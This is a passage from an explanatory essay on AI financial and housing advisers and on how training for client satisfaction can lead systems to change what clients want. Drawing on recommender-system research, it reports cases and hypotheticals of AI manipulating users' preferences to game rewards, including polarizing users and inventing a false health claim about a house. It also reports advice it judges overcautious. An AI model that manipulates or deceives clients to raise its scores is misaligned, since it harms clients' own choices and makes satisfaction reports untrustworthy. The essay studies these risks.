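A model can also be right to bring up something the client left out. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write the prompts they would use to get advice on spending and investing, then gave the usable ones to GPT-5.2. Only 6% of people mentioned liquidity (having money they can get at quickly), but it came up in 84% of the answers, usually as advice to build an emergency fund. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), a press release about an earlier version of the paper, puts the share of answers at 83%. Results were similar overall with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

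The need for spare cash is more plausibly real than a taste for walkable streets. Almost anybody can lose a job or face a large repair bill, and spare cash helps whatever a person's tastes are. Many people also lack it. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that around 40% of those who wrote prompts had less than $10,000 in savings. When Choukhmane and colleagues simulated people following the advice throughout their lives, virtually everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30.

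But the simulation compares the advice with what economists recommend, and can't show whether real people would follow the advice or be glad they had. The model was also too cautious in places. It recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss even when the person had enough savings to avoid them, and retired people in the simulation spent too little of their savings.

The advice wasn't always tailored to the person either. One 25-year-old wanted to go out more without cutting into savings, and said it was hard to justify spending money. After the researchers substituted a simulated person's age, income and savings, the model did suggest a separate "fun" account with $300 to $600 a month. But it first recommended keeping an emergency fund and automatically investing perhaps 15% to 25% of income, which is advice for somebody who saves too little. De Silva told Blumberg that the lean towards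 saving may come from the training text, much of which describes how most people don't save enough.

The study didn't cover housing, but the same need arises there. A couple who put all their savings into the deposit on a $450,000 house will have no savings left to fix the boiler when it fails. An adviser can raise this risk with nearly any buyer without guessing what sort of person the buyer is.

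### Words, groups and defaults

When a client leaves something out, a model can fill the gap from her own words, from what people like her tend to want, or from a default that it applies to nearly everyone. The financial study separates these sources better than the housing audits do. The need for an emergency fund was mostly a default. To separate the other two sources, Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that didn't otherwise reveal the writer's gender.

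GPT-5.2 recommended putting less into diversified stock funds when a prompt came from a woman than when it came from a man. About a third of the difference came from the gender label alone, so the model was relying on an assumption about women in general. The other two thirds remained when men's and women's prompts carried the same label, so they came from what the users had written. Labels giving the user's race made essentially no difference.

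Those two thirds may not reflect what the women wanted. MIT Sloan reports that women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", while men more often used "strategy" and "crypto". A woman who mentions her grocery bill hasn't said that she dislikes risk, but the model may have treated her vocabulary as a sign of caution, much as the chatbots linked dialects with buses and bike lanes. Removing race or gender from a prompt therefore doesn't stop a model from relying on group averages.

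It also leaves the model's defaults in place, which suit some clients better than others. Liu and colleagues, and later Kantharuban and colleagues, found that neighbourhood recommendations for users who gave no sign of their race resembled those for White users. A default is fairly safe for a need that nearly everyone has, such as spare cash, but much less safe for a matter of taste, because clients who don't share the taste have to notice the assumption and correct it.

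The AI may have based its guess about the walkable street on the couple's remark about evenings out or on what parents of toddlers tend to want, or it may recommend walkable streets to everybody. Asking it for its reasons wouldn't settle this, because chatbots' explanations often left out the influence of race. The couple could learn more by starting several new conversations that leave out the evenings, several that replace the toddler with a teenager, and several that give only the price, bedrooms and commute. If the walkable street came up just as often in all of them, the guess had little to do with the couple's evenings out or their child's age.

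## Why might a system trained to satisfy clients change what they want?

An adviser can accidentally change what a client wants through a careless label or a badly ordered set of questions. If a company trains its AI assistant on client satisfaction, the assistant can learn to repeat these mistakes, because training strengthens any behavior that raises satisfaction scores.

Suppose a couple want a large garden, and a property website has ten such houses in their price range and 200 near shops. The website's assistant could look for the best of the ten, or it could get the couple interested in living near shops and offer them the 200. If the company measures only whether the couple like what they see, changing their minds may well score higher, even if nobody intended the assistant to do that.

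Reinforcement learning is the kind of training most likely to make a system change what its clients want. The system tries different actions, a reward function gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and training makes the actions that led to high numbers more common. Recommender systems usually get their rewards from clicks or likes, and chatbots get theirs largely from people's ratings of their answers. Neither kind of reward shows whether the system pleased a client by finding what she wanted or by changing what she wanted.

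### What happened to simulated users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the problem for a news site that tries to predict what its users will click. The site can make better predictions, or it can change its users until they are easier to predict. For example, inflammatory articles might drive away moderate readers and leave a more uniform audience.

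A system won't necessarily act on such an incentive. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise the score. It is "hidden" if the system wouldn't learn that behaviour however long it trained, perhaps because its training never connects an action with later scores. It is "revealed" if the system could learn the behaviour, and "pursued" if the system does it.

In one experiment, changing the training method revealed a hidden incentive even though the reward stayed the same. A simple program played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it half a point in the current round and gained it a full point in the next. The training rewarded only the current round, so the program should never have learned to cooperate, and with basic training it almost never did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring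 fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large groups, the programs often learned to cooperate, probably in part because those that had cooperated scored better later and so avoided being replaced.

The team also simulated a news site on which seeing an article made users more interested in its topic. With the same kind of selection, the site's predictions became accurate sooner, and its users' interests changed faster and further. This suggests that if real readers are influenced in this way, the choice of training method can make the change larger. It isn't evidence that they are, because the researchers built the influence into the simulation.

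A company might not notice its system changing what clients want. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The site has identical records for both, although an article on national politics would suit only Alice. The system cannot observe the students' real interests, but it can earn reward by recommending articles that change them, because those interests affect later clicks.

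Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. In their simulation of political content, a standard algorithm consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations so that later ones matching their new views would succeed more reliably. Suppose two couples using a housing assistant save the same three houses near restaurants, one because they like to walk to dinner and the other because all three houses have a study. If the assistant keeps showing both couples houses near restaurants, the second couple may start to care about restaurants, and the company would see only that its predictions had improved.

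Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way for companies to predict such changes before they release a system, and to train against them:

1. Use records of what past users saw and chose to train a model that predicts how people's preferences would develop under a new recommender.
2. Predict how the same people's preferences would develop if they saw items at random, which stands in for having no recommender.
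3. Train the new recommender to pick items that score well by users' current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random items.

The last step penalizes a recommender for choosing items that appeal to users only because the recommender has changed what they want. Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, judged in each of the three ways. A short-sighted recommender considers only the next choice, while a long-sighted one considers all future choices.

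| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-sighted recommender had the most engaged users, but the items they chose were worth nothing by their own initial preferences. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%. The researchers describe the loss as slight, though a company that earns its money from engagement may consider it large.

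Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender that planned far ahead would act on its incentive to change users' preferences. Simulated users with certain preferences chose more predictably, so recommending to them was more profitable. The researchers say nobody had yet measured how often real recommenders change preferences in undesirable ways.

Neither baseline suits a home buyer very well. Comparing her preferences with her initial ones penalizes an adviser that helped her discover she enjoys walking to the park. The other baseline depends on what she would want after looking at random listings, which few buyers do. Krueger and colleagues had warned about such penalties. They thought it was often better for a system to have no reason to change people's preferences than to have a reason to keep them fixed, because good arguments and evidence change preferences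 too.

### Twenty years of book ratings

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for signs of the problem in real people's Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The study measures a "barrier to exit", roughly how much a user has to do before her ratings show that her taste has changed. Suppose a reader's ratings show an unusually strong taste for thrillers at one point and an unusually weak one later. Her barrier to exit is the sum of her thriller ratings in between. If a recommender kept offering thrillers to someone who was tiring of them, that total would probably be higher.

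After adjusting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the whole period. We would expect this if Amazon's recommendations had made tastes harder to change, but Rystrøm says that the study doesn't provide a "smoking gun". The data contain ratings but not recommendations, so they don't show what Amazon suggested. Only about 50,000 of roughly 15 million users rated enough books, and changed their ratings enough, to have a barrier. The study also has no comparison group of readers who chose books without recommendations, so a change in publishing or in who rates books online could have produced the same trend.

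Rystrøm also describes an earlier study of MovieLens, a non-commercial film site, that gives some reason to doubt the simple story. The films that users saw became slightly less varied over time, but less so among users who followed the site's recommendations than among those who didn't.

### When each client buys only once

Amazon can sell the same reader hundreds of books, so changing her taste can be profitable for years. A property website may help a buyer once a decade, so it gains little from changing what she will want the next time, though it still has some incentive to change her preferences.

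A home search involves many interactions, so what an assistant says on Monday can affect which houses a couple click on by Thursday and which tours they book for Saturday. If the assistant is rewarded for tours, training can reinforce what it said on Monday.

The system can learn from a client who never returns. Suppose an assistant tells 10,000 clients that they are "walkable-neighbourhood people" but doesn't say this to another 10,000. If 1,100 clients in the first group book a tour and 1,000 in the second do, training on bookings will make the remark more common, and a new client may hear it in her first conversation. Training counts every booking equally, even though some of the extra 100 clients may have recognized a need they already had and others may have taken on a new want.

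Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy that somewhat resembles having one-time clients. They kept moving each program between copies of its environment, so that when one program's actions produced a later benefit, another program received it. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the simple games but didn't work well on the simulated news site. Having one-time clients probably offers less protection, since an assistant can work with the same client from her first question to her last tour and receive the benefit itself.

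A short horizon can even make some kinds of influence more attractive. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses trust later. A system that optimizes only for the next click will use clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer period may learn not to. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored training its recommender over longer periods. A housing company that stops measuring at the tour or the sale has a similar problem, because the harm from a disappointing house comes later.

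QuintoAndar, a Latin American housing marketplace, has tested an AI ranking system by its effect on visits. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (Ntimane, Cunha and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's chat assistant, Concierge, which handles both rentals and sales. An ordinary search first finds homes that fit the client's request. A language model then scores each home from 0 to 1 for how well it matches what she wants, and the assistant shows her the top five. In a randomized test in April and May 2026, the model's ranking raised the click-through rate by 5.3% and scheduled visits by 4.8%, compared with the ordinary ranking.

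Ntimane and colleagues treat clicks and later engagement as proxies for satisfaction. A visit is better evidence than a click, because it takes up part of a client's day. But Lo points out that a ranking can increase visits while leaving out the cheapest suitable home, since clients can't book visits to homes they aren't shown. The test also didn't measure what clients wanted before and after using the assistant, so it can't show whether the assistant changed anyone's preferences.

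The system QuintoAndar tested probably had only a weak incentive to change what clients want. Its developers gave the language model written instructions and did not train it on clicks or visits. They did compare two versions by the clicks and visits each produced, which is a mild form of the selection that revealed hidden incentives in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. One comparison allows little selection, but a company that ran hundreds and always kept the winner would be selecting for anything that raises visits, including changes in what clients want.

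Ntimane and colleagues plan to have Concierge use feedback from clicks, saved homes and scheduled visits, and to optimize its ranking and follow-up conversation together. The assistant could then be rewarded for what it says as well as for the homes it shows, which would strengthen the incentive to change what clients want.

They also developed a written profile of each client, which wasn't part of the live test. It is based on her previous profile, latest conversation, clicks, and visits. When these sources conflict, the most recent and explicit statement takes priority. That is sensible if she changed her mind on her own. But if the assistant talked her into something last week, the updated profile will record the new want as her own and give the old one less weight.

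### Whose opinion of the house counts?

Most training methods avoid this choice by assuming that a person has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper drops the assumption. It introduces the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, a model in which people's judgements can change and an AI can affect them. The model has five parts:

*M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R<sub>θ</sub>⟩*

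- *S* is the set of possible states of the world, such as which house the client owns.
- *Θ* is the set of outlooks she could have. An outlook *θ* includes everything that affects how she judges outcomes, such as her tastes, beliefs and mood.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the AI, such as making a pitch or saying nothing.
- *T* gives the probability of each next state and next outlook, given the current ones and the AI's action.
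- *R<sub>θ</sub>* is the number that a client with outlook *θ* would give to one step, such as a year in a particular house.

An ordinary Markov decision process gives each step a single value, whereas a DR-MDP gives the same year in the same house a separate value for each outlook the client could reach. If no policy is best according to all of those outlooks, somebody has to decide which one to use.

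Suppose a client will live in her next house for ten years, and her adviser has two options. It can say nothing, in which case she buys house A, or it can make a pitch that changes how she sees both houses, in which case she buys house B. A year in each house is worth this much to her:

| Her outlook | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|
| As she is now | 6 | 4 |
| After the pitch | 3 | 9 |

The pitch and the purchase happen at the same time, and the client's original outlook determines the value of the first year. Saying nothing is the inaction policy, the baseline for judging whether the adviser has influenced her. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give the adviser. In the table, *θ<sub>t</sub>* is the client's outlook at the start of year *t*, where *t* runs from 0 to 9.

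| Objective | How it scores the ten years | Say nothing, house A | Pitch, house B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each year by her outlook at the time, *θ<sub>t</sub>* | 10 × 6 = 60 | 4 + 9 × 9 = 85 | B |
| Final reward | Every year by her outlook at the end, *θ<sub>10</sub>* | 60 | 10 × 9 = 90 | B |
| Initial reward | Every year by her outlook at the start, *θ<sub>0</sub>* | 60 | 10 × 4 = 40 | A |
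| Natural-shift reward | Each year by the outlook she would have had if the adviser had said nothing | 60 | 40 | A |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the adviser may not change how her outlook develops | 60 | Not allowed | A |
| Myopic reward | Only the current year, by her current outlook | 6 | 4 | A |
| Privileged reward | Every year by one outlook, *θ\**, that the developer picks | 60 by the original outlook, 30 by the new one | 40 by the original outlook, 90 by the new one | Depends on the outlook |
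| ParetoUD | By every outlook separately. An option must be at least as good as inaction by all of them, and no other such option may be better by one outlook and no worse by the rest | 60 and 30 | 40 and 90, so it fails by the original outlook | A |

With real-time reward, the pitch lowers the score by two points in the first year, when house B is worth 4 instead of 6. It raises the score by three points in every later year, so the total is ahead after two years, by 13 to 12. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two outlooks and no way back. If the changed person's average score would be higher than the highest the unchanged person could reach, making the change earns more real-time reward over a long enough period. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to this objective, because each click reflects the user's outlook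 at that moment.

Under final reward, the adviser can gain from changing the client's outlook within the first year. After a year in house B, she would rate it a 9 with her new outlook, whereas she would have rated house A a 6 if the adviser had said nothing. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after they have read it. A persuasive answer can therefore influence the person who grades it. The same incentive exists when a client buys only once and rates her adviser just after its pitch.

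Real-time reward also adds scores the client gave before the pitch to scores she gave after it, when her outlook had changed. This makes sense only if a 9 means the same thing both times. The pitch may simply have made her readier to give high scores. If her new 9 is worth less than about 6.2 on her old scale, house A has the higher total.

Under initial reward, the adviser gains nothing from a client's new enthusiasm, but it can keep serving a wish she has outgrown. Suppose she dreams of restoring a farmhouse, buys one, and hates it within a year. Judged by her original preferences, every further year there is still a success, so an adviser with this objective would encourage her to stay. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a man who wants to be a poet but would be miserable as one.

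Natural-shift reward allows for changes in the client's outlook that would have happened anyway. In the table it gives the same result as initial reward only because her outlook stays the same unless the adviser makes its pitch. Suppose instead that she would have adopted the new outlook on her own after four years, perhaps when her child started school. House A would then score 4 × 6 + 6 × 3 = 42, and house B would score 4 × 4 + 6 × 9 = 70. Natural-shift reward would favour house B, while initial reward would still favour house A. But the adviser would need to know how she was going to change, and the objective gives no credit for helping her reach a better outlook than she would have reached alone.

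Myopic reward favours house A partly because the pitch and the purchase happen together. If the adviser could make the pitch a week earlier without losing any reward, it would have no reason to make or avoid it. But if it happened to do so, it would then recommend house B.

The constrained objective and ParetoUD are the most cautious. The constrained objective rules out the pitch even if the client would be grateful for it. ParetoUD would allow the pitch if she now valued a year in house B at 6 or more, because she would then be no worse off under either outlook. But when outlooks disagree sharply, ParetoUD may allow nothing except inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases developers may want to ask whether to build the system at all.

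These two objectives and natural-shift reward also depend on what counts as doing nothing. A housing assistant has to show its listings in some order, and the order may affect what the client wants. If the company's usual list put house B first and the client bought it, the baseline would be different.

Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight objectives either encourages undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful. Privileged reward can give the right answer whenever one outlook deserves priority, but only if the developer already knows which one.

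### A lie and a fact with the same numbers

Suppose the adviser's pitch is that the air on house A's street is bad for small children's lungs, and that the air around house B is unusually clean. The adviser made this up, and the client never finds out. She would worry about her toddler in house A, so a year there is worth only 3. In house B she feels relieved every morning, so a year there is worth 9.

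Now suppose the adviser tells her something true instead. At eight on a weekday, the drive to work from house A takes an hour, not the 40 minutes she had assumed. House B is a short walk from a train that would get her there in 20 minutes. She checks both claims, and they are right. A year in house A is now worth 3 to her, and a year in house B is worth 9.

Both stories use the same numbers in the two tables, so each objective gives the same answer in both. Real-time and final reward favour the pitch, even when it is a lie. The initial, natural-shift, constrained, myopic and ParetoUD objectives favour saying nothing, even when that means not telling the client about an extra 40 minutes of driving a day. Privileged reward gives a sensible answer both times if the developer picks the client's original outlook in the first story and her new one in the second, but the developer can't tell from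 the numbers which outlook to pick.

Carroll and colleagues give their own pair of examples with identical numbers. In one, an AI shows a man conspiracy theories until he wants to see more of them. In the other, an AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise, and once she has more energy, she approves of the nudges. Many people would object to the first and welcome the second.

One could object that the model leaves out whether the client's beliefs are true. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change in belief generally shouldn't count as a change in what a person values. A developer could record the client's beliefs separately from her values and judge every year as she would if she knew the facts. In the story about the air, house A would then win by 60 to 40, because the pitch was false and her original outlook was sound. In the story about the commute, house B would win by 90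 to 30, because she had valued house A using a wrong driving time.

This settles the two stories, but only because somebody added the truth to the model and decided that it mattered. It doesn't help when a pitch changes no beliefs about the houses. If the adviser says "You're walkable-neighbourhood people", the client's numbers may go from 6 and 4 to 3 and 9 while she knows the same facts about both streets. Her old outlook contained no error, and her new one may not either. To judge whether that influence was legitimate, the developer would have to look at how the adviser changed her outlook, and the numbers don't include that.

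## What changes when the purchase is costly to undo?

If an adviser changes a client's outlook just before she buys a house, her choice will be expensive to reverse. That expense makes it more valuable to find out beforehand whether the house will suit her. It also makes her later opinion of it harder to interpret, because people tend to accept what they can't easily change.

### What it costs to undo a purchase

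A couple who buy the wrong house can sell it and buy another, and most of the cost comes from selling. American sellers typically pay the two agents 5% to 6% of the price, according to Clever Offers' *2025 Data*. They also pay 1% to 3% in closing fees, such as lawyers' fees and transfer taxes, according to AARP's *The Real Costs of Selling a Home*. Buyers' closing costs average 1.04% of the price, according to LodeStar's *2026 Purchase Mortgage Closing Cost Data Report* (2026). Georgia CEO's *Home Buyers Spend Almost $32,000 in Expenses Beyond the Down Payment* (2026) reports that recent buyers also spent about $3,000 on moving.

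| Cost of changing houses | Estimate | If both houses cost $450,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' commission on the sale (Clever Offers) | 5–6% | $22,500–27,000 |
| Seller's closing fees (AARP) | 1–3% | $4,500–13,500 |
| Closing costs on the next house (LodeStar) | 1.04% | $4,680 |
| Moving (Georgia CEO) | $3,032 | $3,032 |
| Total | | About $35,000–48,000 |

The total varies a lot by place, mainly because of transfer taxes. In Delaware, closing costs average 3.06% of the price. Some companies quote far higher selling costs. Opendoor's *How Much Does It Cost to Sell a House in 2026?* (2026) puts them at 10% to 15% of the price. That figure must include more than commission and closing fees. Opendoor also buys houses directly from owners, so it gains if the usual way of selling looks expensive.

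Buyers may not have these costs in mind when they choose. Those in the survey that Georgia CEO covered expected to spend $8,083 beyond their down payment but spent $31,502, nearly half of it on repairs and improvements in the first year. Buyers who underestimate their initial costs by that much probably have little idea what it would cost to undo the purchase.

### When renting first pays

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why a decision that can't be undone deserves extra caution. A government considering whether to clear an old forest can wait, learn more about what the forest is worth, and still clear it later. Once it has cleared the forest, it can't bring the old forest back, whatever it learns. Keeping the choice open while learning more therefore has a value, which economists call quasi-option value.

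Suppose the couple have found a three-bedroom house on a cul-de-sac, a 20-minute drive from the nearest restaurant. If it suits them badly, they will sell it and buy elsewhere. This would cost them about $32,000, using the low end of each range in the table and excluding moving costs. They could instead rent nearby for a year before buying, which would cost an extra $9,000 for the additional move and any rent beyond what owning would have cost them.

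Let *p* be the chance that the area is a bad fit, *L* the cost of undoing the purchase and *c* the cost of renting first. If they buy now, their expected loss is *pL*. If they rent first and learn for certain whether the area suits them, they lose *c* whatever happens. Renting first pays if

*p > c / L = 9,000 / 32,000 ≈ 28%*

At a 20% chance of a bad fit, buying now has an expected loss of $6,400, so the couple should skip the rental. At 40%, the expected loss is $12,800, and renting first saves them $3,800 on average. The quasi-option value is the full $12,800, because if they learned nothing from a year of renting, they would still face the same 40% risk.

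An adviser's guess about an unstated need can move the couple across the 28% line, even if the adviser isn't confident in it. Suppose the chance of a bad fit is 20% if they don't need a walkable street and 80% if they do. If the adviser thinks there is a one in three chance that they need one, the overall chance of a bad fit is 40%. Renting first would be worthwhile if the chance that they need one were anything above about 14%. So a hunch far too weak to justify telling the couple what sort of people they are can still justify suggesting that they try the area.

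The answer is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Rent first if the chance of a bad fit exceeds |
|---|---|
| As above | 28% |
| Undoing the purchase costs $48,000 | 19% |
| Renting reveals only 70% of bad fits | 40% |
| House prices rise 2% during the year | 56% |
| The couple rent for one month, at a cost of $3,000, and it reveals half of bad fits | 19% |

If undoing the purchase costs $48,000, the couple should rent first even at a 20% risk, and the adviser's guess makes no difference. If renting reveals only 70% of bad fits, it saves them an average of $8,960 at a 40% risk, $40 less than it costs. The price rise matters so much because 2% on a $450,000 home adds another $9,000. An adviser that presented the 28% as a fact about the couple would hide how much it depends on these assumptions.

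The calculation also treats the cost of a bad fit as the price of moving. A couple who would rather put up with the house than pay $32,000 lose less than that, while a couple who move lose more, because they also spend unhappy months in the house before it sells. The calculation also assumes that they care only about average costs, that a similar house will still be for sale in a year, and that the second house will suit them. They could learn about the street by renting, but they wouldn't discover problems with the house itself, such as the damp in the back bedroom.

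The most doubtful assumption is that renting reveals what the couple are like without changing them. After a year on the cul-de-sac, they may have made friends there, bought a second car and stopped missing restaurants, in which case the trial would have partly created the fit it was meant to test.

### Does later contentment vindicate the adviser?

People sometimes become fonder of a choice because they can't change it. In *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), Harvard students took a photography course, made two prints each, and had to give one up. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, and the others had to decide for good. Students whose choice was final came to like the print they kept more, relative to the other one, than students who could still swap. A separate group of students predicted that being able to swap would not affect their feelings.

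The analysis included only 25 students who lived with their choice, and they knew before choosing whether it was final, so those with no second chance may have chosen more carefully. A second experiment ruled this out. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and chose between their third and fourth favourites to take home. The experimenter told them only after they had chosen whether they could exchange the poster within a month. About half predicted how they would rank the posters 15 minutes later, and the rest waited and ranked them again. Among those who waited, the chosen poster rose by about 0.7 of a place when the choice was final and hardly moved when it wasn't. Yet when 89 other students read descriptions of both versions, 66% preferred the one that allowed exchanges.

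Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, warn of a flaw in many older experiments on how choosing affects liking. Someone who picks the poster she ranked lower has shown that her ranking was slightly off, so her second ranking will tend to favour the poster she picked even if her taste never changed. This could explain part of a rise in liking within one group, but it can't easily explain the difference between two groups of poster choosers who were randomly assigned after choosing.

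Nobody seems to have published a preregistered direct replication, but related experiments mostly agree. Li, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction*, asked 130 students in Shanghai to hire one of three candidates for an imaginary company. The 64 students who could revise their decision became less satisfied with it, although only three revised it. A review, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), calls the earlier evidence unequivocal, which seems too strong. In a later poster study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*, people who settle for "good enough" were happier with a final choice, but people who search for the best option were happier when they could change their minds. A client who has compared 60 listings may well be searching for the best option.

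A house falls between the two conditions, since the owner can exchange it, but only at great expense. She also lives in it for years, so it affects her daily life more than a poster would. The effect might be stronger for a house because she has more reason to make the best of it, or weaker because she has to face a problem like a bad commute twice a day. The experiments aren't evidence against renting first. Gilbert and Ebert themselves give a place of residence as an example of a choice worth keeping open when people know little about it beforehand.

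The main consequence for the adviser is that a client's contentment is weak evidence that the advice was good. Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that 90% of clients end up content in the house that was better for them and 80% end up content in the worse one. If an adviser is equally likely to recommend either, learning that a client is content raises the chance that she got the better house from 50% to only 53%. Learning that she is discontented would tell the adviser more, raising the chance that she got the worse house from 50% to 67%. The same pattern holds whenever most people come to like where they live.

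The philosopher Jon Elster described a more troubling version of this in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster calls such a preference adaptive because it has shifted to fit what the fox can have, without the fox intending or noticing it. He distinguishes this from learning by asking whether the preference would change back if the options did. If the couple come to prefer their cul-de-sac but would want to live in town again as soon as they could afford to sell, their preference has merely adapted. If they have tried both and still prefer the cul-de-sac when they could live in either, they have probably learned something about themselves.

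An adviser could rarely apply this test to its own clients, because the couple would have to live in both places. But it explains why "they're happy there now" is a poor defence of a wrong guess. The couple may have made themselves happy in spite of the advice.

### Is buying a home a life-changing decision?

Some philosophers think certain decisions change people so much that comparing their satisfaction before and after makes little sense. Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. A shopper makes a very small decision when she picks one of several identical cans of soup without any reason to prefer it. Ullmann-Margalit calls making a very large decision "opting". A person opts when she knowingly makes a choice that will transform her and that she can't take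 back, and when the life she turned down continues to affect her.

Ullmann-Margalit heard of a man who put off having children because his friends had all become boring once they had them. He eventually had a child and became as boring as he had feared, but he was happy. He hadn't wanted the preferences that parenthood would give him, but he approved of them once he had them. Ullmann-Margalit doubts that anyone can say whether he chose rightly without first deciding whether to judge by his earlier or his later preferences.

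Most home purchases meet only part of her definition. Buyers usually know that they are making a large decision, and they may think for years about a house they narrowly lost. But they can reverse the purchase at a cost of perhaps a tenth of the home's price, although they can't recover the time, such as a child's primary-school years. A purchase also doesn't usually transform the buyer. The German buyers who moved in order to own ended up only slightly more satisfied with their lives, although a person's values could change a great deal without affecting their satisfaction.

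For the couple, having a child was a much better example of opting than buying a house will be. Their purchase may be closer to what Ullmann-Margalit calls drifting, in which people make a big change through small steps without facing it as one decision. They might choose a house for its third bedroom, then need a second car to reach the nursery, then stop seeing friends in town, and so become a suburban family without having decided to. An adviser that considers only the next viewing wouldn't help them notice this.

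In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can change someone. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what she couldn't have learned without an experience of that kind, and personally transformative if it substantially changes her core preferences or how she experiences being herself (Friedman, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, 2015). Having a first child can be both. Paul argues that a prospective parent can't choose in the standard way, by estimating how good each outcome would be for her, because she can't know what parenthood will be like or what she will care about afterward.

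A buyer can learn most of what she needs to know about a street by renting there, and most of what she needs to know about owning a boiler from somebody who owns one. The rent-first calculation depends on this, because it would be useless if nobody could estimate the chance of a bad fit and no trial could reveal it. An ordinary purchase is epistemically transformative only in small ways and seldom personally transformative. The exceptions are moves that change how someone lives, such as leaving a city for a remote village or joining a religious community. An adviser should be more reluctant to predict how a client will feel about such a move, and other people's average satisfaction is a weaker guide.

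Richard Pettigrew thinks people can still choose rationally in such cases. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that a person treat her past, present and future selves rather like members of a group, and give each one's values some weight:

*V(h) = w<sub>past</sub> u<sub>past</sub>(h) + w<sub>present</sub> u<sub>present</sub>(h) + w<sub>future</sub> u<sub>future</sub>(h)*

Here *u* is how much each self values living in home *h*, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose a woman is choosing between a flat in town and a cottage in a remote village:

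| Self | Flat | Cottage |
|---|---|---|
| Past, when she swore never to leave the city | 7 | 2 |
| Present | 7 | 4 |
| Future, after some years in that home | 6 | 9 |

With weights of 10%, 30% and 60%, the cottage scores 6.8 and the flat 6.4. With weights of 20%, 40% and 40%, the flat scores 6.6 and the cottage 5.6. The method shows her that the decision depends on the weights, but she has to supply them, and Pettigrew leaves her a good deal of freedom in choosing them. Her scores at different times also have to be comparable, as with real-time reward.

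An adviser that set the weights for the buyer would decide how much her present self counts relative to her future self. If it gave her future self most of the weight, it could justify nearly any house she would learn to love, including one it had talked her into. Several of the formal training objectives had the same problem.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) raises the related concern that AI systems can give people the appearance of a consequential choice while weakening their ability to make one. The paper argues that such systems should be judged by whether they protect and develop that ability. Its argument is philosophical, and it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs. Still, a couple who choose from five houses that an assistant has ranked, using reasons it gave them, could appear to make a big decision while doing very little of the deciding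 themselves.

### Better off by whose judgement?

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that people who design how others choose should aim to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". This standard seems well suited to an AI adviser because it relies on the client's opinion rather than the adviser's taste in houses. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) explained how the standard applies to three kinds of case.

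In the easiest kind of case, people already have a clear preference and need help acting on it. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so he is glad when his doctor texts him a reminder. The housing equivalent is telling the couple how long their commute takes at rush hour.

Sunstein also covers people who know they struggle with self-control, such as a smoker who wishes he could quit. A client might ask her assistant to hide every house above $450,000 because she knows she would be tempted by one. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had a self-control issue. Sugden pointed out in a 2018 reply that the survey question began with the statement that many people believe they have one, which is itself a nudge.

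The standard is hard to apply when people would be content either way. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose employer or insurer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She prefers it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, she starts out in an expensive plan with better cover and prefers that one. Each default makes her better off by her own later judgement, so that judgement can't be used to choose between them. An adviser that steers the couple towards either the cul-de-sac or the walkable street has the same problem if they would come to love either one.

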